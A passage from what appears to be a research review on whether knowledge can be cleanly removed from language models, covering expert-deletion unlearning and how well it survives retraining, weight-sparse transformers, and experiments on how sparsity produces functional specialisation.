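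| The same model with the new experts put back | 80.8% | 80.1% |
| Unlearning alone | 41.6% | 81.8% |

Deleting the new experts removed only about a third of the accuracy above guessing. The rest came from the original experts or from parts that this training never changed, such as attention. But putting the new experts back after the unlearning restored almost all of the lost accuracy. Evidently, the new experts and the rest of the model could each support many of the same answers, so the method had partly copied the knowledge instead of moving it.

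A control experiment on another model, Intern-S2, shows that the new experts nevertheless mattered more to the score than randomly chosen original experts. Deleting the new experts lowered the score from 79.4 to 64.3 percent, while deleting the same number of original ones lowered it only to 78.9 percent.

Jin and colleagues emphasise how well the removal survives further training. After 250 million tokens of general instruction data, with life-science material left out, the Qwen model scored 42.8 percent, compared with 78.3 percent for their best unlearning baseline. But they kept the new experts in the model during this training and deleted them afterwards, which someone who downloads the released model can't do. When they trained the model without the new experts, its score rose from 32.4 to 63.0 percent, almost exactly its score before the unlearning step. The training restored what unlearning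 had suppressed but not what the deletion had removed, and Intern-S2 showed the same pattern.

### Sparse connections and separate structure

Other methods constrain a model's connections without assigning subjects to particular weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (OpenAI, 2025) trained transformers in which most weights must be zero. For a set of simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss. Ablating a circuit severely impaired performance on its task. They could also train a sparse model together with an existing dense one, using linear maps to translate between their activations.

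*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many of the remaining weights in such models can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. However, it describes these models as retaining only some language modelling ability. Circuits for different tasks can also share weights, even when the circuits are small. Roland and colleagues cite an experiment by Golechha and colleagues in which training encouraged clusters of neurons that interact little. The circuits became smaller, but the clusters did not become more specialised in particular tasks.

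*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, by AlKhamissi and colleagues, trains for modular reasoning, with specialization modelled on the brain. Salomone and colleagues cite it as an example of developers getting clean modularity by training for it, and contrast it with Command A+, whose experts are mostly entangled.

A much smaller experiment shows that separate structure achieves little by itself. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, connected two sub-networks of 100 neurons each. Each sub-network received a different handwritten digit. Together they had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not. Each sub-network could therefore specialise in its own digit and pass on only whether that digit was odd or even.

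The researchers varied the number of connections between the two halves and measured specialization in three ways. By two of the measures, specialization began to rise only when fewer than 1 percent of the possible connections were present. By the third, it rose earlier but stayed modest until only about 11 percent of them were present. So a network that looked clearly divided on a wiring diagram could have two halves that both processed both digits. The researchers later found in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025) that specialization also required separable features in the input, and that it emerged more easily when the network had few resources.

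All parts of a transformer share the residual stream, which is a wide connection between them. Experts and attention heads are separate parts of the architecture, but the results from these small networks give no reason to expect that this alone would make their functions separate.

### What follows for ordinary training

Ordinary training can also produce some separation between capabilities. Command A+ has removable Arabic experts although nobody trained it to have them, and the dense models that Han and colleagues studied used partly different neurons for different abilities without any special training. A dense model might even contain a removable part for biology that nobody has found.

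Ordinary training never requires the model to work with a chosen part missing. Selective gradient masking, the reinforcement learning method and REX all do, and they also stop selected text from changing the rest of the model. Without these constraints, a subject can spread to any weight that helps to predict it, as r and f both did in the example. Separation can still arise if it reduces interference, but training does not require it to be complete or to follow the boundaries a developer cares about. The need for special methods is therefore good evidence that ordinary training does not reliably produce parts that developers can remove cleanly.
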